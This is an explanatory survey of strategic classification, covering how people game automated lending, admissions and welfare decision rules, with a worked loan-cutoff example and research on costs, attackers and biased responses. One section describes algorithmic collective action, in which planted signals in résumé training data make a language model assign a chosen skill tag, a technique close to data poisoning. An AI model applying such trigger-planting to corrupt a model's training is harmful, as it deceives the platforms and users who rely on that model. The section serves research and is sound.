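# Strategic manipulation by the people an AI decision system judges

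## How a decision rule changes the behaviour it measures

Lenders, employers, universities and welfare offices use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a payment. If the people being judged know or can guess what a system takes into account, some of them will change what it records about them. This is called strategic manipulation. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on the problem, mentions people who open extra credit accounts before they ask for a loan, and students who switch schools to get a better class rank. Strategic manipulation need not involve lying, and it is not always bad for the institution, since a student who studies harder because of an entrance exam is also responding to a decision rule.

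A decision subject is the person or organisation that a decision system judges and that gains or loses by the result. A feature is a recorded fact about the subject, such as income or the number of missed payments. The decision rule is the function that turns the features into a score or a yes or no. Institutions usually derive this function from training data, which consists of records of past subjects. Each record contains the subject's features and a label, meaning the outcome that the institution later observed, such as whether a borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for the function whose outputs agree best with the labels. Many systems end with a threshold rule, under which everyone with a score at or above a cutoff gets a yes and everyone else gets a no.

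All of this assumes that the same features will go with the same outcomes in new subjects. But the people in the training data often had no reason to alter a feature, because nobody was using it to make decisions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Studies have found that children's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books their parents own, so a school could use that number to predict which applicants will do well. The correlation is real, but once parents learn that the school counts books, they can buy books that nobody will read. The number then predicts less than it did, because households that own many books for the old reasons are mixed with households that bought them to get a child admitted.

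In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) calculate the error that manipulation causes in a simple case. A statistician fits a linear prediction to records that nobody has manipulated, then publishes it. Each extra unit of one feature raises the prediction by β. People in the next cohort want a high prediction and can inflate the feature by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2, where c measures how hard the feature is to fake. They gain βa, so they stop at a = β/c, where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. The prediction is then too high by β²/c. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error, so people have most reason to inflate the features that are most useful for prediction. Everyone in this case inflates by the same amount, so the ranking of subjects stays the same, but it can change when some people can fake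 a feature more easily than others.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Charles Goodhart, who co-wrote that paper, had made the point in words almost half a century earlier. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he wrote that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is known as Goodhart's law. People usually quote it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about audits of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

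Campbell's law dates from about the same time. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which began as a conference talk in May 1974, that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart. Campbell's example was achievement tests: when scores become the goal of teaching, they become a poorer measure of what pupils know, and the teaching also gets worse.

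The economist Robert Lucas published a related warning in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. He argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy and will behave differently when it changes.

None of these gives the amount of accuracy a particular rule will lose. Calculating that requires specifying what people know, when they act and what they must spend or give up to do so.

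### The order of play

Research on the problem mostly uses a game with two sides, which runs like this:

1. The institution commits to a decision rule. It knows what its subjects are like in general, but not who will turn up.
2. The subjects see the rule, or part of it.
3. Each subject decides whether to change any features, and bears the cost of doing so.
4. The institution applies the rule to the features that the subjects now show.

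Hardt and colleagues call the institution Jury and the subject Contestant. The rule f gives +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. The manipulation cost c(x, x′) is what the subject spends in money, effort or risk to change their features from x to x′. The subject's best response is the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′). Because a yes is worth 2 more than a no, a subject who would otherwise get a no changes their features only if some acceptable set has a manipulation cost below 2, and then chooses the set with the lowest cost. A subject who already qualifies for a yes changes nothing. The institution's payoff is its accuracy, which is the share of subjects for whom the decision, made on the features they show, matches the truth about the features they started with.

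In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move, here the institution's decision rule, and the other side responds. Going first can be an advantage, even though the subjects get to react and the institution does not. An institution that can work out people's best response to each rule it might announce can choose the rule that will perform best after they have reacted. An institution that fits its rule to old records and publishes it also goes first, but it doesn't use this advantage.

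*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) compares this order of moves with the alternatives, using email spam as its running example. If spammers had to reveal their changes first, the filter's designer would have the convenience of an ordinary fitting problem on the changed messages, but spammers hardly behave this way. If both sides chose at once, without knowing the other's choice, the designer could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone. The designer can safely play an equilibrium choice only if the spammers are rational, the equilibrium is unique, and the spammers know nothing about the filter. A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones arrive violates the last condition, and a loan applicant who discusses applications with friends the bank has turned down presumably does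 too.

The advantage of going first also depends on the institution keeping its word. Hennessy and Goodhart cite a 2022 result by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik that, when people manipulate their data and differ among themselves, the institution should commit in advance to a rule that will look inefficient afterwards. Once people have responded, the data may favour a different rule, which tempts the institution to switch. People who expect a switch will prepare for the rule they expect and give less weight to the one the institution announced.

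How much of the rule subjects see in the second step varies widely. Most of the theory assumes they see all of it. Podimata calls this assumption "far from the truth" but defends it as a way to study the worst case. Assuming they see nothing would be no safer. Hardt and colleagues point out that details of a rule can leak, that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

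### A lender with a cut at 60

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and their scores are spread evenly over that range. Applicants who score 60 or above will repay, and those below 60 will not. Past borrowers did not know the score would matter, so the training data show this pattern clearly, and any competent algorithm will set the cutoff at 60. On the old records, this rule approves 40% of applicants and makes no mistakes.

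The lender now announces the cut. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get approved, and doing so does not change whether they repay. (In the notation above, each point costs 0.1, so 20 points cost 2, which is what approval is worth.) An applicant at 55 adds five points and one at 41 adds nineteen, but one at 30 would need thirty and does not try. Everyone from 40 upward therefore reaches the cut, and the lender approves 60% of applicants instead of the 40% it expected. The extra 20% are the applicants who started between 40 and 60. The lender has approved all of them wrongly, and they hold a third of its loans.

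Nobody who would have repaid is refused, so all the errors are approvals of people who will not repay. The manipulation is also visible in the data, with a fifth of all applicants at exactly 60 and nobody between 40 and 60. This pattern arises because the decision is yes or no, so only people within reach of the cutoff have any reason to inflate their figures. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a higher prediction is always worth having, so everyone inflates.

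The lender's rule still gets four decisions in five right because raising a score is costly. If points were free, every applicant would show a score of 60 or more, the lender would approve them all, and 60% of them would default. Hardt and colleagues read Goodhart's law as suggesting that a rule open to public scrutiny loses its accuracy and becomes useless. The law gives the direction of the effect, but the size depends on how far people can afford to raise their scores.

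The example simplifies real life. Behaviour changes abruptly at 40 because all the applicants know the cutoff, face the same costs and calculate perfectly. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, reports the criticism that these standard assumptions produce sharp jumps that often do not match what people do. A real lender would more likely see some applicants at 50 who never try to reach the cutoff and a few at 35 who reach it.

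### Gaming and improvement

The applicants who moved from the forties and fifties up to 60 were gaming the rule, which means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. Parents who buy books to raise an admissions score are also gaming, since storing more books in the attic doesn't make the child a better student. Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also improves the outcome. For example, a pupil who studies for an entrance exam gets a higher mark and also arrives at the school knowing more.

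Whether a change counts as improvement or gaming depends on its effect on the outcome, not on the motive. The pupil may study only to get in and plan to forget everything by October, but whatever the pupil still knows when term starts is improvement. If the child takes the new books out of the attic and reads them, buying them may turn out to be improvement too. Much real behaviour is a mixture. A preparation course for an admissions test, for example, probably teaches some of the subject and some tricks for the test. An institution that sees only the final score cannot tell how much of each it is rewarding.

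Much of the theory assumes that every change a subject makes is gaming. In the game of Jury and Contestant, the institution gets credit for matching the truth about the subject's original features, so no change can count as a real improvement. The loan example makes the same assumption, and its 20% error depends on it. Suppose instead that the applicants who started between 40 and 60 had raised their scores by paying down other debts, and that this made them as reliable as someone who had started at 60. The scores would move exactly as before and the lender would approve the same 60% of applicants, but the error would be zero.

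### Where the research comes from

People worried that predictions could change what they predict long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their history with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast prompts activity that changes the outcome, so the economy cannot be forecast by theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon found a partial solution. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers from 0 to 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal. A forecast published at that point comes true.

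Computer scientists came to the problem largely through spam and fraud, where early models tended to assume an adversary whose gain is exactly the learner's loss. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer dropped that assumption and let the learner commit to a rule before the adversary responds. Hardt and colleagues (2016) applied the same order of play to people seeking school places or credit, and named the field strategic classification. They found an efficient way to fit a rule for one broad family of manipulation costs, and proved that for costs in general even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule is also intractable, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021, first released in 2020) modelled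 any prediction that changes the population it is about, with strategic classification as a special case. In one of their examples, a bank expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even though the customer has not altered any feature. They also worked out when repeated retraining converges.

Economists were meanwhile working on much the same problem under the heading of manipulable data. Hennessy and Goodhart point to Frankel and Kartik, Ball (2022), and Björkegren and colleagues (2020). In Ball's work, the institution underweights some features to discourage manipulation and overweights others so that the score is right on average. Björkegren and colleagues went beyond simulations and tested a manipulation-proof rule on real people.

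## Telling decision subjects apart from outside attackers

Every applicant in the loan example wants a loan. A lender should write down this assumption about who manipulates the system before choosing a defence, because other people may also have reasons to interfere with the data. A competitor might want the lender's model to fail. A gang might submit hundreds of applications in stolen names to find out which ones pass. Both are outside attackers, people whom the system isn't judging and who want it to fail or to serve some other end.

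The table compares typical cases. Real people can match one column on some rows and the other column on the rest.

| | Decision subject | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A favourable decision about themselves | Wrong decisions, or use of the system for another purpose |
| Payoff | Gains from a yes, correct or not | In the standard model, gains from any error |
| Cost | Weighs money, effort and risk against the value of a yes | Usually modelled as a limit on how far a record can move, with every move inside the limit free |
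| Knowledge | The published rule, rumours, friends' results | Often the results of systematic probing, sometimes a copy of the model |
| Numbers | Many people, each changing one record | Often a few people, who may control many records |
| Legal standing | Usually free to apply, sometimes entitled to reasons or an appeal | No claim to a decision, and may break the law just by getting access |
| Legitimate interest | A qualified applicant has a good claim to a yes | Usually none, though testers hired by the institution use the same methods |

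### Who wants which answer

Only the difference in the payoff row changes the mathematics. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) describes each person by their features x, their true label y (+1 if qualified, −1 if not) and a number r, which measures how much they prefer a yes to a no. A negative r means the person would rather get a no. The best response works as before, except that a yes is now worth r, so the person picks the features z that maximise r·1[h(z) = +1] − c(z; x), where 1[h(z) = +1] is 1 if the rule h gives a yes and 0 otherwise.

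The preference set R contains the values that r can take. If R = {0}, nobody cares about the result and the problem is ordinary machine learning. If R = {1}, everyone wants a yes equally, as in the loan example. An outside attacker corresponds to R = {1, −1} with r always equal to −y, so the preferred result is a yes for every unqualified record and a no for every qualified one.

An institution can therefore begin with two numbers for each group it worries about: how much a qualified member wants a yes, and how much an unqualified member does. For loan applicants, both are positive. The signs can also depend on something other than qualification. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of rules that selected people for scarce COVID-19 tests. People who could work from home wanted a test, while people who would lose their income if they tested positive preferred to avoid one.

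Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that if everyone wants a yes, manipulation can reduce the institution's accuracy only on unqualified people. Changing a feature to turn a no into a yes causes an error if the person is unqualified, but corrects one if they are qualified. An outside attacker can cause errors on both groups.

### Applicants mistaken for attackers

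Suppose the lender mistakenly prepares for attackers. In the loan example, applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get approved, so with a cutoff at t the lender approves everyone whose original score is at least t − 20. An attacker who controlled a qualified applicant's record would instead lower the score by up to 20 points to get a refusal, and the lender would approve that record only if its original score was at least t + 20.

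A cutoff of 80 makes no errors on real applicants, because everyone who started at 60 or above can reach it and nobody else can. But the lender who fears attackers predicts errors on 40% of applicants, because it imagines those between 60 and 100 lowering their scores below the cutoff in order to be turned down. It predicts the same error rate for every cutoff from 40 to 100, including 60. Refusing everyone also gives 40%, so by this reckoning the best cutoff is no better than refusing everyone.

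If bad loans cost more than missed ones, the lender will choose a cutoff of 80 or higher, and it has no reason to avoid 100. At 100, the applicants who started between 60 and 80 cannot reach the cutoff. The lender therefore refuses half of all the people who would have repaid, to guard against something that no applicant wants to do.

In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured this kind of overcaution in image recognition. They trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes of animals and vehicles. With ordinary training, it got 93.1% of unaltered pictures right, but its accuracy fell to zero when an opponent could alter the pictures slightly. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for alterations that cause any error, raised accuracy against such an opponent to 45.5% but cut accuracy on unaltered pictures to 79.8%.

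The next experiment considered opponents who gain only when the network mistakes an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. A network trained against just those errors got 73.4% right when it faced these opponents, compared with 67.4% for the adversarially trained network. It also did better on unaltered pictures, getting 85.1% right. The narrower defence is risky if the defender misjudges the opponent's motives, because it got only 33.4% right against an opponent who wanted any error. The opponents were simulated and the inputs were photographs, so the results give little indication of how large these gaps would be in lending, but the trade-off should be similar.

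Many security researchers would still call the manipulating applicant an attacker, and the mathematics supports this view for unqualified applicants. An unqualified applicant and an attacker with an unqualified record both want a positive decision, so a defence that stops one from passing as qualified should also stop the other. Security engineers also have good reason to consider what people can do before what they want, since motives are hard to check.

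The label "attacker" is right when the person has no claim to a decision, like someone who applies in a stolen name or breaks into the lender's database. Preparing for an attacker is also sensible when the institution cannot tell what its opponents want, or when a single wrong approval would be disastrous. Even then, some knowledge of motives can help. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that impersonators try to get a higher security clearance, not a lower one.

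Someone who pays off a credit card the week before applying for a loan is not an attacker. An applicant who submits a fake payslip is harder to classify. This is fraud, and the lender can reasonably refuse the loan and report it. But the forger, like other applicants, still wants to be approved, so the lender should not fit its decision rule as if qualified applicants were trying to be rejected.

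### How much data the lender needs

Preferences could also affect how many examples a lender needs. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the theory of how many examples make it likely that a learned rule is nearly as accurate as the best rule of its type. That number depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom rules of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension, which counts the combinations of decisions after people have responded to the rule. If this dimension is d, then on the order of (d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best accuracy with probability 1 − δ.

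They calculate the strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. With k features, it is no larger than the ordinary VC dimension of k + 1, whatever mixture of preferences people have, as long as the preferences are bounded and the same change is equally hard for everyone. In the loan example, this is because a preference only shifts the cutoff a person effectively faces by 20 points up or down, which gives the lender's rules no new ways of telling people apart.

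The result does not hold if the cost of changing features differs from person to person. Sundaram and colleagues construct a case with two features in which everyone wants a yes and the strategic VC dimension is infinite, so no number of examples gives a guarantee. They place n people at the same point and draw a circle around them with 2ⁿ marked spots, one for each possible group of those people. Each person can move only to the spots for groups that include them. If the lender draws a straight line that accepts only one spot, exactly the people in that spot's group get a yes, so the lender can produce any pattern of decisions by moving the line. These costs are unrealistic, but real applicants do differ in how easily they can change their features, so a lender cannot assume that the guarantee holds. The theory also assumes training data with unmanipulated features and a known r for each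 person, which few lenders have.

Finding the best rule can be computationally hard even with plenty of data. Suppose some linear rule would make no mistakes after everyone has responded to it. If the same change is equally hard for everyone, a computer can find such a rule efficiently when every unqualified person wants a yes at least as much as any qualified person does. This condition covers attackers and applicants who all want a loan equally. If some qualified people want a yes more than some unqualified people do, the problem can become NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists think none exists. The example used to prove this includes no attackers, only people who want a yes to different degrees.

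Randomising the decision rule can work as a defence against subjects but not against attackers. When changes take money or effort, subjects will do less for a chance of approval than for certain approval. Sundaram and colleagues found cases where a random choice between linear rules classifies everyone correctly, although no single linear rule does. The usual attacker model instead allows free changes up to a limit, and under that model randomising between rules cannot classify everyone correctly unless one of the rules already does so alone.

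Results for nonlinear rules looked contradictory for a while. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) showed that essentially any type of rule that is learnable without manipulation stays learnable with it. The paper represents possible changes as a graph that links each set of features to the ones a person could switch to. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) let people move anywhere within a fixed distance along a line, and found a very simple type of rule that becomes unlearnable. These rules, which no lender would use, accept only a few isolated points, placed so that tiny shifts in their positions determine which people can reach them. The paper also proved that a learnable type of rule stays learnable if both the rules and the possible moves can be written with arithmetic, comparisons,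 exponentials and logarithms, which covers most models in practical use.

### Subjects who want the right answer

Some people would rather have a correct decision than a favourable one. A user of a film recommendation service, for example, gains nothing from a prediction that they will love a film they would hate. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends the usual model to include such people. In this model, each person acts on what they believe they will gain, based on private information that may be wrong. Incentives are aligned if some rule makes no more errors on the features people choose to show than the best rule would make on their original features.

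In the simplest example, users have a rough idea of their own true label and move towards the side where they think they belong. In simulations, this helped the system across a wide range of error in what users believed about their labels. An institution with subjects like these should explain its rule as clearly as it can, so that their changes are more useful. A few loan applicants may behave this way, such as a cautious borrower who would rather be refused a loan than lose a house.

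The same framework lets an engineer switch between assumptions about what people want by changing one term. A common way to fit a linear rule penalises examples that the rule gets wrong, or gets right with little room to spare. Using people's altered features in this penalty doesn't work well, because those who move stop exactly at the cutoff and have no room to spare. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead start from the original features and add a term for the distance the person would be willing to move. The penalty is max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2z‖w‖)}, where w holds the weights, ‖w‖ is their length and 2 is the furthest anyone will move. Setting z = 1 describes people who want a yes, and z = −y describes attackers. For people who want the right answer, z is their own guess at y.

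### Advisers and officials

A paid adviser is not the person the lender judges, but wants the client to be approved. The client's aim stays the same, but achieving it costs less. In the loan example, approval is worth 2 and each point costs 0.1. If a consultant charges 0.5 for a trick that halves the cost of a point, a client can gain up to 30 points before the expense outweighs the approval. With a cutoff of 60, the lender then approves everyone from 30 upward, and its errors rise from 20% to 30% of applicants. If an AI assistant gives the same advice free, applicants can gain up to 40 points, and half of the approved loans go bad. With a cutoff of 80, which produced no errors before, the lender would then approve everyone from 40 upward.

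The lender should still treat the clients as subjects, but it can no longer rely on its old estimate of their costs. An adviser who sees hundreds of decisions also learns more about the rule than any one applicant could. The clients' changes will look alike, which may help the lender spot them. Most of the theory works out each person's response separately, but *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) lets one person's manipulation affect another's. It shows that under certain conditions there is a single stable outcome, which a computer can find efficiently, and that an institution can learn a rule that takes this outcome into account. The model has no adviser, but it could describe clients whose shared trick becomes riskier as more of them use it.

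A system needs a different defence against officials who alter other people's records. In Colombia, for example, some officials manipulated the poverty scores that decide who gets benefits. An official may act for votes or a bribe, can change many records, and may have access to fields that the subject could never change. The family that benefits may know nothing about it. An official could also make a qualified family look ineligible because it refused to pay, whereas manipulation never harms qualified people when subjects act for themselves. Auditing the officials makes more sense than raising the cutoff for everyone they register.

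### Groups that coordinate

Loan applicants respond to a finished rule, but a group can also act earlier by changing the data from which an institution will learn its next rule. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, with gig workers in mind. Members of a collective agree to put an unusual signal in their data, such as a formatting quirk, and to pair it with a label they want, such as "highly skilled". If the platform's model learns the pairing, it will give that label to anyone who shows the signal later.

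A small group can do this because few other people's data contain the signal it plants. Let α be the share of people in the collective and ξ the share of ordinary people whose data would contain the signal anyway. Let Δ, at most 1, measure how strongly ordinary data favour some other label for people with the signal. If the platform learns the best possible classifier, the planted signal works on at least 1 − ((1 − α)/α)·Δ·ξ of people. For example, if one ordinary person in 10,000 would show the signal anyway, a collective containing one in every 1,000 people succeeds at least 90% of the time, even when Δ is 1.

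The experiments trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, using 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. The researchers inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word in some of the 25,000 training résumés, then put the dash in all the test résumés and counted how often the model gave the tag they wanted. Unlike instructions hidden in a résumé for a language model to follow, the dash has no meaning to the model until training gives it one. Over more than 2,000 training runs, the method worked consistently when the researchers changed both the text and the tags of fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the training data.

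Workers may not be able to change their tags, so the researchers also tried altering only the text of résumés that already had the desired tag. This required altering about 10% of those résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. The changes reliably got the tag onto the model's list but did not reliably make it the top prediction.

No workers took part, and getting real people to join may be the harder problem. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues suppose that membership costs c and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the members' benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds c/(1 − γ). With a planted dash, γ could be close to 1, since anyone who hears about it can type one. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) notes that changing their data can expose members to risk, so they may also want assurance before they take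 part. It gives a method for estimating a collective's chances in advance, and its results imply that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

*Sync or Sink* (2025) extends earlier work to groups whose members coordinate imperfectly, and to several groups acting at once. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits on success that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. They check these limits on synthetic and US Census data.

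Planting a signal is technically very close to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data, and the two would look much the same in a platform's records. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues nevertheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the collective's members are pursuing their own legitimate interests. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research on using such strategies to get underrepresented musicians heard on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), by contrast, describes users who set out to make a platform's recommendations worse in protest at one of its policies. These users are decision subjects with an attacker's aim, and the platform might do better to negotiate over the policy than to filter their data.

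## Estimating how far people will move

The lender in the loan example can avoid every error by setting its cutoff at 80, but only because it knows that applicants will add up to 20 points. A real lender doesn't know this number. It can estimate the number from what applicants stand to gain and what raising their scores would take, or from signs in its records of what they did, but both methods can mislead it.

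### Gains, costs and reach

In the standard model, a person's best response is the set of features x′ that maximises v·f(x′) − c(x, x′). Here v is what a yes is worth to the person, f(x′) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of moving from their current features x to x′. A person's reach is the furthest they will go to get a yes.

If each point costs k, the reach is v/k, which in the loan example is 2/0.1, or 20 points. If instead each point costs more than the last, so that d points cost qd²/2, the reach is √(2v/q), which is also 20 points when q is 0.01. The same applicants move to the same place in both cases, so a lender with records from only one cutoff can't tell which kind of cost its applicants face.

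The choice of cost function matters when conditions change. If the loan doubles in value to the applicant, or an AI assistant halves the cost of raising a score, the reach grows to 40 points under the per-point cost but only to about 28 under the quadratic cost. With a cutoff of 60, the lender would wrongly approve 40% of all applicants under the per-point cost and about 28% under the quadratic cost.

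The form of the cost matters even more if the reward rises gradually. Suppose the lender replaces the cutoff with an interest rate that falls a little with every point, so that each point is worth 0.05. If each point costs 0.1, nobody moves. Under the quadratic cost, everybody adds 0.05/q, or five points, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

With a yes-or-no rule, both costs produce the same heap at exactly 60, which economists call bunching, and the same gap below it, because 59 earns nothing and 61 costs more than 60 but earns no more.

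Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that the model produces such a break for any cost that rises continuously with distance. Letting costs differ between people doesn't remove the gap. An applicant at 50 who finds it hard to gain points may give up, but nearly anyone at 59.9 would make the effort to gain the tenth of a point needed to reach 60. If people settle for a nearly optimal response, some may go as far as 61, but still nobody stops at 59.

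### Scores without a gap

Real scores often show neither a heap just above the cutoff nor a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan, yet the distribution is smooth around 620. Restaurants on the review site Yelp gain customers when their average rating rounds up to the next half star, and some post fake reviews. Even so, ratings do not pile up at the rounding points.

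Scores on New York's high school exit exams did cluster just above the pass marks, but this was because teachers adjusted scores as they graded. The cluster disappeared after grading reforms in 2012, although students presumably wanted to pass as much as before. A teacher can set a score at exactly the pass mark, but a student who studies harder can't control the result that precisely.

The smooth distributions are evidence against the assumption that everyone knows the cutoff and can hit it, but they don't show that people leave their scores alone. Lenders in 2003 didn't all use the same cutoff, and many looked at other information too, so borrowers had no single number to aim for. Even full disclosure may not make the assumption true. In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, people who saw the weights in a decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction,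 but by widely varying amounts.

### People who aim and miss

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model of such people. Each person acts as if the cutoff were the true one plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given that mistaken cutoff, the person calculates as precisely as anyone in the standard model.

Suppose that in the loan example σ is 5 points, the cutoff is 60, and three applicants start at 50. The first thinks the cutoff is 57, raises their score to 57 and is refused. The second thinks it is 64 and pays for four more points than they need. The third thinks it is 72 and doesn't try, because gaining 22 points would cost more than the loan is worth. At this cutoff, wrong approvals fall from 20% of applicants to 8%.

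The noise also means that raising the cutoff to 80 no longer works as a defence. The lender would wrongly refuse 12% of applicants, because many who started between 60 and 80 aim too low or don't try. The best cutoff is 60 again. Anyone who has to move succeeds at most half the time, so each point the lender adds to the cutoff turns away more good borrowers than bad ones. This result assumes that applicants trust their guesses. Applicants who knew their guesses could be too low would probably aim a few points higher, and more of them would get through.

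Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general result for rules with a single score. It covers any population in which nobody spends more on changing their score than a yes is worth to them, and nobody does worse when the cutoff falls. Under mild conditions, the best cutoff for such a population is no higher than the best cutoff under the standard model. A lender that assumes perfect responses will therefore tend to be too strict, which hurts qualified applicants.

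A lender can estimate σ without putting any rule into force, for example by asking a random sample of applicants where they think the cutoff is. It can also limit its study to applicants who could affect the choice of cutoff. If it is confident that the best cutoff lies between 60 and 80 and that nobody will add more than 20 points, these are the applicants who score between 40 and 80. In the bound that Jagadeesan and colleagues derive, the number of responses the lender must observe is proportional to the square of this group's share of applicants. Studying 40% of applicants instead of all of them therefore cuts the number by 84%.

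### Errors that lean one way

Random noise poorly describes mistakes that many people make in the same direction. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person who calculates perfectly with one who follows prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. This person feels losses more strongly than gains, and judges both against a rough idea of their current position. They also give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. With one setting of the paper's formula, a 5% chance of approval counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance counts as 60%.

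These biases can shorten or lengthen a person's reach. The paper's default setting counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains. If applicants weigh what they give up to raise their scores this heavily, and nothing else changes, their reach falls from 20 points to about 9. A lender that keeps its cutoff at 80 then refuses everyone who started between 60 and 71, which is 11% of applicants. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. Under-defence is the opposite error, which occurs when people go further than a rational person would because they overrate a slim chance or dread rejection.

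In simulations on credit data, a rule fitted for rational subjects got 76.1% of decisions right when the subjects were rational but 69.5% when they were biased. A rule fitted for biased subjects got 82.4% right on biased subjects and 77.0% on rational ones. On a set of American income data, however, it did about three points worse on rational subjects than the rule fitted for them. The biased subjects were simulated with the same theory of bias that their rule assumed, so these results show how much accuracy a wrong assumption can lose, but they are no evidence that real applicants behave this way. To find that out, a lender would need records of the same people before and after they responded. Lv and colleagues show how to estimate the strength of each bias from such records.

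Applicants who don't know the rule may copy someone who was accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who change their features until they resemble an accepted person they can see. An applicant with a score of 45 whose friend got a loan with 61 will add 16 points. If the friend had 70, the applicant would need 25 points and would give up.

When people imitate in this way, their responses depend on which approvals they hear about, as well as on the rule and their own features. The standard model allows only for the last two. Each new approval can also give other people a new target, and scores could cluster around those of well-known successful applicants, some way above the cutoff. Lv and colleagues assume this imitation and do not measure it. They fit their rule to simulated imitators and randomly vary which accepted people each one can see,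 so that the rule doesn't depend on one pattern of who sees whom.

### Guessing the cost wrongly

If a lender knew everyone's costs exactly, it could often cancel out the effect of manipulation, as the cutoff of 80 does for perfect responders. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study an institution that must commit to one rule based on a guess about those costs. They prove that for any two costs that grow with distance but weight the features differently, there is a population on which a rule that is perfect under one cost does no better than a coin toss under the other.

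The population in that proof is contrived, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a more ordinary one. Qualified and unqualified people form two groups of equal size, each with a bell-shaped distribution that has the same spread in every direction. If each group's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the best rule misclassifies 2.3% of people. Under their formula, an error of one standard deviation in estimating how far people will move raises this to 8%, and an error of two raises it to 25%.

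Misjudging the cost of changing a feature causes the largest errors when the feature is easy to change, because reach is value divided by cost. Suppose the value is 2. If a point costs 0.1 and the lender guesses 0.11, its estimate of the reach is off by less than two points. If a unit of another feature costs 0.01 and the lender guesses 0.02, the error in the cost is the same size, but the estimated reach is off by 100 units. A lender with limited time for research should therefore focus on the features that are easiest to change.

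Overestimating how far applicants can raise their scores can lead a lender to refuse qualified people, because they also have to raise their scores to meet the cutoff, and some can't raise them enough. Suppose applicants' true reach is 20, but the lender assumes 30 and sets the cutoff at 90. It then wrongly refuses the qualified applicants who started between 60 and 70, a tenth of all applicants. If it had instead assumed a reach of 10 and set the cutoff at 70, it would have wrongly approved a tenth.

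Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend starting from a range of plausible costs and choosing the rule whose worst result over that range is least bad. They give efficient algorithms for fitting linear rules this way. A lender that knows only that the reach lies between 10 and 30 points would choose a cutoff of 80 and be wrong about at most 10% of applicants. With a cutoff of 90, it could be wrong about 20%. The guarantee covers only costs inside the range, but a very wide range can leave the lender with a poor worst case.

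### When people believe an AI is judging them

Many people know that a machine is assessing them but not what rule it applies. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested whether knowing only this changes how people present themselves. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, they found that people who expect an AI assessor describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

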